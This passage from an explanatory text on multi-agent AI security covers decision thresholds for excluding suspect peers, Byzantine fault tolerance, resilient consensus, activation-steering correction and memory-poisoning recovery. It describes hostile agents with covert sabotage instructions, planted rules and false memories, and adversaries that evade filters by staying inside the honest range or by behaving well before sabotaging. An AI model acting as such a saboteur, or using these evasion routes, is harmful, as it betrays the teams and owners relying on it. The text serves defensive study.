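An observer is rarely certain about a peer, so it has to choose a response that makes sense even if its verdict is wrong. The simplest choice is whether to keep the peer or exclude it. Let p be the probability that the peer is hostile, L the loss from keeping a hostile peer, and C the cost of losing a cooperative one. Keeping the peer has an expected cost of p · L, and excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C. Exclusion is therefore cheaper if

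p · L > (1 − p) · C, which means p > C/(C + L).

Suppose that losing a cooperative coder costs $1,000 and a hidden security hole costs $20,000. The threshold for excluding the coder is then a 1,000/21,000, or about 5 per cent, chance that it is hostile. If the observer thinks the chance is 10 per cent, keeping the coder has an expected cost of $2,000 and excluding it $900, so the observer should exclude it even though it is probably cooperative. When hostile agents are rare, most of the peers that this rule excludes may be cooperative. An exclusion is then weak evidence of hostility, and the observer shouldn't report it to other agents as misconduct.

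The threshold depends on how much sabotage or losing the coder would cost. It rises to 50 per cent if nobody else can write the code and losing the coder would also cost $20,000. It is 67 per cent if the coder works on a test copy of the website, where sabotage could cost at most $500.

The rule also assumes that excluding a hostile peer costs nothing and that its replacement is safe. Taken literally, it would mean rejecting every new coder in a market where 5 per cent are adversarial. If switching always costs R and the replacement has a probability b of being hostile, the expected cost of switching is R + b · L, so switching makes sense only if p > b + R/L. With R at $1,000 and b at 5 per cent, the threshold is 10 per cent.

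### Checking the work first

The observer can often check the coder's work before deciding. Suppose a $50 review finds the flaw in a hostile coder's work 90 per cent of the time and wrongly rejects a cooperative coder's work 2 per cent of the time. If the observer excludes any coder whose work fails, the expected cost of checking is

50 + p · 0.1 · 20,000 + (1 − p) · 0.02 · 1,000.

| Probability that the coder is hostile | Keep | Exclude | Check |
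| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $20 | $999 | $72 |
| 1% | $200 | $990 | $90 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $950 | $169 |
| 15% | $3,000 | $850 | $367 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $500 | $1,060 |

Checking has the lowest expected loss for any probability between about 0.4 and 31 per cent. The option to check therefore raises the threshold for immediate exclusion from 5 to 31 per cent, which spares many cooperative coders. But if the check finds only 30 per cent of planted flaws, it has the lowest expected loss only between about 1.2 and 6.2 per cent.

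### Matching the response to the peer

The observer has other options too, and the best one depends on why the peer is doing harm.

| Response | In the login task | Suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | End the coder's part in the project | Adversarial peers | Loses a useful peer if the verdict is wrong |
| Reduce influence | Give the coder's opinions less weight | Faulty peers | The coder can still do harm through its own actions |
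| Restrict authority | Stop the coder from publishing or reading stored passwords | Adversarial or compromised peers | Slows honest work |
| Verify each contribution | Test every change before using it | Faulty and uncooperative peers, and unclear cases | Misses flaws that the tests don't cover |
| Change the incentives | Pay only when the code passes hidden tests | Uncooperative peers | An adversary may value the sabotage more than the fee |
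| Redirect | Restate the task and ask the coder to try again | Faulty peers and some compromised ones | An adversary can pretend to comply |
| Repair | Remove planted instructions and false memories | Compromised peers | Usually needs the owner's help |

An observer that can't tell which kind of peer it has should prefer responses that work for several kinds and are easy to reverse. Restricting a peer's authority also makes it safer to wait for more evidence. If the restriction cuts the possible loss from $20,000 to $2,000, the threshold for exclusion rises from 5 to 33 per cent. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) lists several such measures, including isolated test environments, narrowly scoped credentials and human approval for sensitive actions. But the evidence for safeguards in general is thin. In the studies the paper reviews, researchers had directly tested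 only 278 of 660 attack-safeguard pairings.

With an uncooperative peer, the observer can use conditional cooperation, working with the peer as long as it does its share. Suppose the coder earns $20 from each honest job and can save $30 by skipping the tests, but loses all future work if the observer notices. If q is the probability after each job that there will be another, the coder can expect q/(1 − q) more jobs. Honest work is then more profitable if 20 · q/(1 − q) > 30, which means q must be above 0.6. If the observer notices only half of all shortcuts, q must be above 0.75. The observer should allow for an occasional failure, since a weak but honest coder will also fail some tests.

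### Correcting an agent instead of removing it

An observer with access to a compromised agent's model may be able to correct it while it works. When AcMAS flags an agent, it moves the agent's activation vector h towards the prototype of normal behaviour μ and has the agent write its response again:

corrected h = h + λ · (μ − h), where λ = (δ − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12).

Here δ is the agent's distance from the prototype, and 0.12 is the threshold for flagging it. At a distance of 0.35 or more, λ is 1 and the prototype replaces the vector completely. The tester in the earlier example had a distance of 0.17, so AcMAS would move its vector about a fifth of the way to the prototype.

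The prototype has a length of at most 1, but h can be much longer, so a small correction mostly shortens h and barely changes its direction. The tester's vector would go from (5, 1) to about (4.1, 0.9), and its distance from the prototype would be 0.15, still above the threshold. If both vectors had length 1, the same correction would reduce the distance to 0.11. The software may well rescale them, but the formula doesn't include that step.

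In tests by Xu and colleagues, teams completed on average 98 per cent of tasks with correction (97 per cent in the paper's introduction) and 83 per cent when G-Safeguard isolated the agents it flagged. Attacks succeeded about 3 per cent of the time with correction and 13 per cent with G-Safeguard. But the two methods also differ in how well they detect attacks, so these averages don't show how much of the gain comes from correction.

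Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using AcMAS's own detector for both responses. They tested it on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents. Five agents each did one part of the work, such as finding documents or writing the final answer. When AcMAS corrected the flagged agents, the five agents completed 98 per cent of tasks and 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 68 and 15 per cent when it isolated them. The isolation results are identical to G-Safeguard's on the same questions, which is odd because G-Safeguard is a much weaker detector.

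"Completed" means only that the team produced a final answer, right or wrong. Xu and colleagues report that correction also restored near-perfect task performance in separate tests. Isolation would probably do better if another agent took over the isolated agent's job. Correction leaves the planted text in place, so the agent may read it again. It also pulls a wrongly flagged agent towards ordinary behaviour, which could make it drop an unusual but correct objection.

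An observer without access to the model can try talking to the agent. *Who's the Mole?* (Xie et al.) compares two responses to the hostile agent that argues for inferior solutions. "Kick" removes the agent, while "Guide" talks to it as the client would, over several turns, reminding it of its role and the task's goal.

Removal worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, where it raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. On coding problems, it lowered accuracy in all three team structures, while guidance raised it by 2 to 4 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that coding benefits from having more agents. Consistent with this explanation, the hostile agent had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 points on coding, compared with 12 to 14 on one set of knowledge questions. In terms of the exclusion rule, removing the hostile agent seems to have hurt the coding teams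 more than keeping it.

These results cover only one kind of sabotage, and the hostile agent was an ordinary language model with covert instructions. A reminder of the real task may counteract such instructions, but an owner who wants the sabotage can repeat them. Guidance is therefore more promising for compromised agents than for adversarial ones.

### Tolerating hostile agents without identifying them

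A team can also organise its work so that a few hostile agents can't decide the outcome, even if no one knows which agents are hostile. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how loyal generals can agree on a plan when some generals are traitors who may send different messages to different generals. Computer scientists now call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether through error or malice.

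Suppose the planner tells the coder and the tester either to publish the website or to wait. All honest recipients must do the same thing, and if the planner is honest, they must do what it says.

Three agents can't guarantee this if one of them may be hostile. Suppose the planner tells the coder to publish, but the tester reports that the planner told it to wait. The coder can't tell from these messages whether the planner or the tester is hostile.

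- If the tester is lying, the planner is honest and the coder must publish.
- If the planner is hostile and gave contradictory orders, the coder and the tester must still do the same thing.

Neither the coder nor the tester can tell these cases apart, so both have to obey the planner either way. A hostile planner can therefore get the coder to publish while the tester waits.

The same limit applies to larger teams. If a method let 3f agents tolerate f hostile ones among them, three agents could each simulate f agents and tolerate one hostile agent among the three, which is impossible. Without signatures, a team of n agents can therefore guarantee agreement despite f hostile ones only if n is at least 3f + 1.

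Four agents are enough to tolerate one hostile agent. If a reviewer joins the team, the planner has three recipients, and each tells the other two what the planner said. Every recipient then has three reports and follows the majority. If the planner is honest and one recipient lies, each honest recipient has two true reports and one false one. If the planner is hostile, the recipients are all honest and have the same three reports, so they make the same decision. This takes 9 messages, while tolerating two hostile agents among seven takes 156.

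Signatures remove the limit because recipients can compare a planner's contradictory signed orders and prove that it cheated. Lamport and colleagues show that honest agents can then agree however many traitors there are. But they may agree on a bad order, since a hostile planner can sign the same one for everyone. To get a correct answer, the team needs enough honest agents that can work it out. An observer that collects the answers itself needs 2f + 1 answers so that most come from honest agents, and those agents must all give the same right answer.

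### Ignoring extreme values

When agents have to agree on a number, such as how many hours a job will take, they can use a method called resilient consensus. Each agent ignores the f highest and f lowest values it receives and works with the rest. If five agents propose 10, 12, 13, 15 and 50 hours and f is 1, the values left are 12, 13 and 15.

A hostile value can remain only if it lies within the range of the honest ones. If it were higher than every honest value, the f values removed above it would also have to be hostile, making f + 1 hostile agents, one more than the method allows.

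In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested this with 15 honest agents that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. All the agents ran on a small Llama model. With two or four hostile agents added, the honest ones agreed in 0 to 80 per cent of runs without the filter, depending on the setting, and in 90 to 100 per cent with it. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

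Some of this gain is unrelated to security. Even with no hostile agents, a filter that removed six values from each end raised agreement from 60 to 100 per cent, probably because it left the agents with less to disagree about. When hostile agents were present, they pushed towards the extremes and didn't know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest range.

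Other tests of language-model agents seem to contradict one another, probably because agents can check the answers in some tasks but not in others. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), where agents also had to settle on an arbitrary number, with no correct answer to check, one Byzantine agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Groups without hostile agents did better when their instructions didn't mention that there might be some. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), agents solving mathematics problems, whose answers they could check for themselves, kept their consensus with up to six malicious agents, or 85.7 per cent of the group. This result doesn't refute the 3f + 1 limit, because that limit is about the worst possible attack.

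Text answers have no highest or lowest value, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* adapts the filter to use scores. Each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers, then ignores up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that score below its own. It revises its answer using the rest. The network must have enough links to stay connected after this filtering.

The paper compares this filter with a method that relies on agents' self-reported confidence. Each team had four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85 to 17 per cent when the team relied on reported confidence. With the filter, it went from 83 to 82 per cent. Like SentinelNet, the filter protects the answer but can't distinguish weak senders from hostile ones.

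### Choosing between tolerance and identification

The main advantage of tolerance is that it works before a hostile agent has done anything suspicious. An observer can't identify an adversary that has behaved perfectly for 50 jobs, but a team that requires several independent approvals can still stop it from publishing bad code on the 51st. The drawback is that several agents have to solve or check the same problem.

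Tolerating bad agents also requires a reliable limit on their number. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this number can grow as an infection spreads from agent to agent. A team of ten can tolerate three compromised agents, but the guarantee ends when a fourth accepts the planted instructions.

Honest agents' mistakes also count towards the limit, and *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that these mistakes may not be independent if agents share a model, instructions or sources. Suppose each of ten reviewers makes a particular mistake 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, more than three reviewers make it at once about 0.1 per cent of the time. If six of them are copies of one model and always make it together, more than three make it at least 5 per cent of the time. Using different models helps, although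 they may have been trained on some of the same data.

Telling cooperative peers from adversarial ones lets the observer use a single specialist without duplicating its work, and keep a known adversary out of later projects. But this depends on evidence, which a careful adversary withholds for as long as it can.

The two approaches can support each other if the observer correctly identifies the hostile agents. A team of ten with three hostile members is exactly at the 3f + 1 limit. If the observer removes one of the hostile agents, the remaining nine can easily tolerate the other two. If it removes an honest agent, three of the remaining nine are hostile, and the guarantee no longer holds.

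### What remains after the culprit has gone

Removing a hostile coder leaves its code on the website and the false password rule in the project notes. As Yang and colleagues put it, "containment is not recovery". Harm can persist in memory, files, credentials, delegated authority and any new agents the hostile agent started. To recover, the observer must trace all of these, cancel the authority, repair the damage and check that the system is safe again. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

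An observer that revokes an agent's access can easily overlook permissions the agent gave to others. Suppose the coder gave a helper agent permission to edit the login files. If the observer cancels only the coder's key, the helper can keep working unless the system checks the whole chain of permissions. Any passwords the coder copied also remain usable until somebody changes them.

False memories are hard to remove cleanly. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document whose payment procedure is valid only until 30 June. The agent remembers the procedure but not the date, and in July it sends money to an obsolete account. The researchers tested 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2 per cent of cases.

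The researchers then gave each poisoned agent a neutral prompt to clean up its memory. In only 56.1 per cent of these cases did the agent remove or neutralise the malicious content and keep all the harmless memories it needed. Changing only the memory system made a difference of up to 41.3 percentage points, so the chances of recovery depend partly on choices the agent's owner makes before an attack.

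Restoring a backup can also restore the corruption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which a planted rule stays inactive for months. Deleting the email that carried the rule doesn't remove it from the agents' memories, and replacing the model doesn't remove it from a malicious add-on. If the agents can also change the backups, an ordinary restore may bring the rule back or fail. The observer therefore needs to know when the corruption began and which backups predate it.

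*PropGuard* (2026) repairs the agent where the contamination started, has it write a new response, and repeats the later steps with that response. In the login project, this could correct the false password rule and the code that other agents based on it. It can't undo actions outside the team, such as publishing the website. Repeating the right steps requires a record of who wrote what and who relied on it, and the team has to start keeping that record before it suspects anyone.

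If the verdict was wrong, the observer can use the same record to correct any reports it sent to other agents and to restore an innocent coder's permissions and deleted work.
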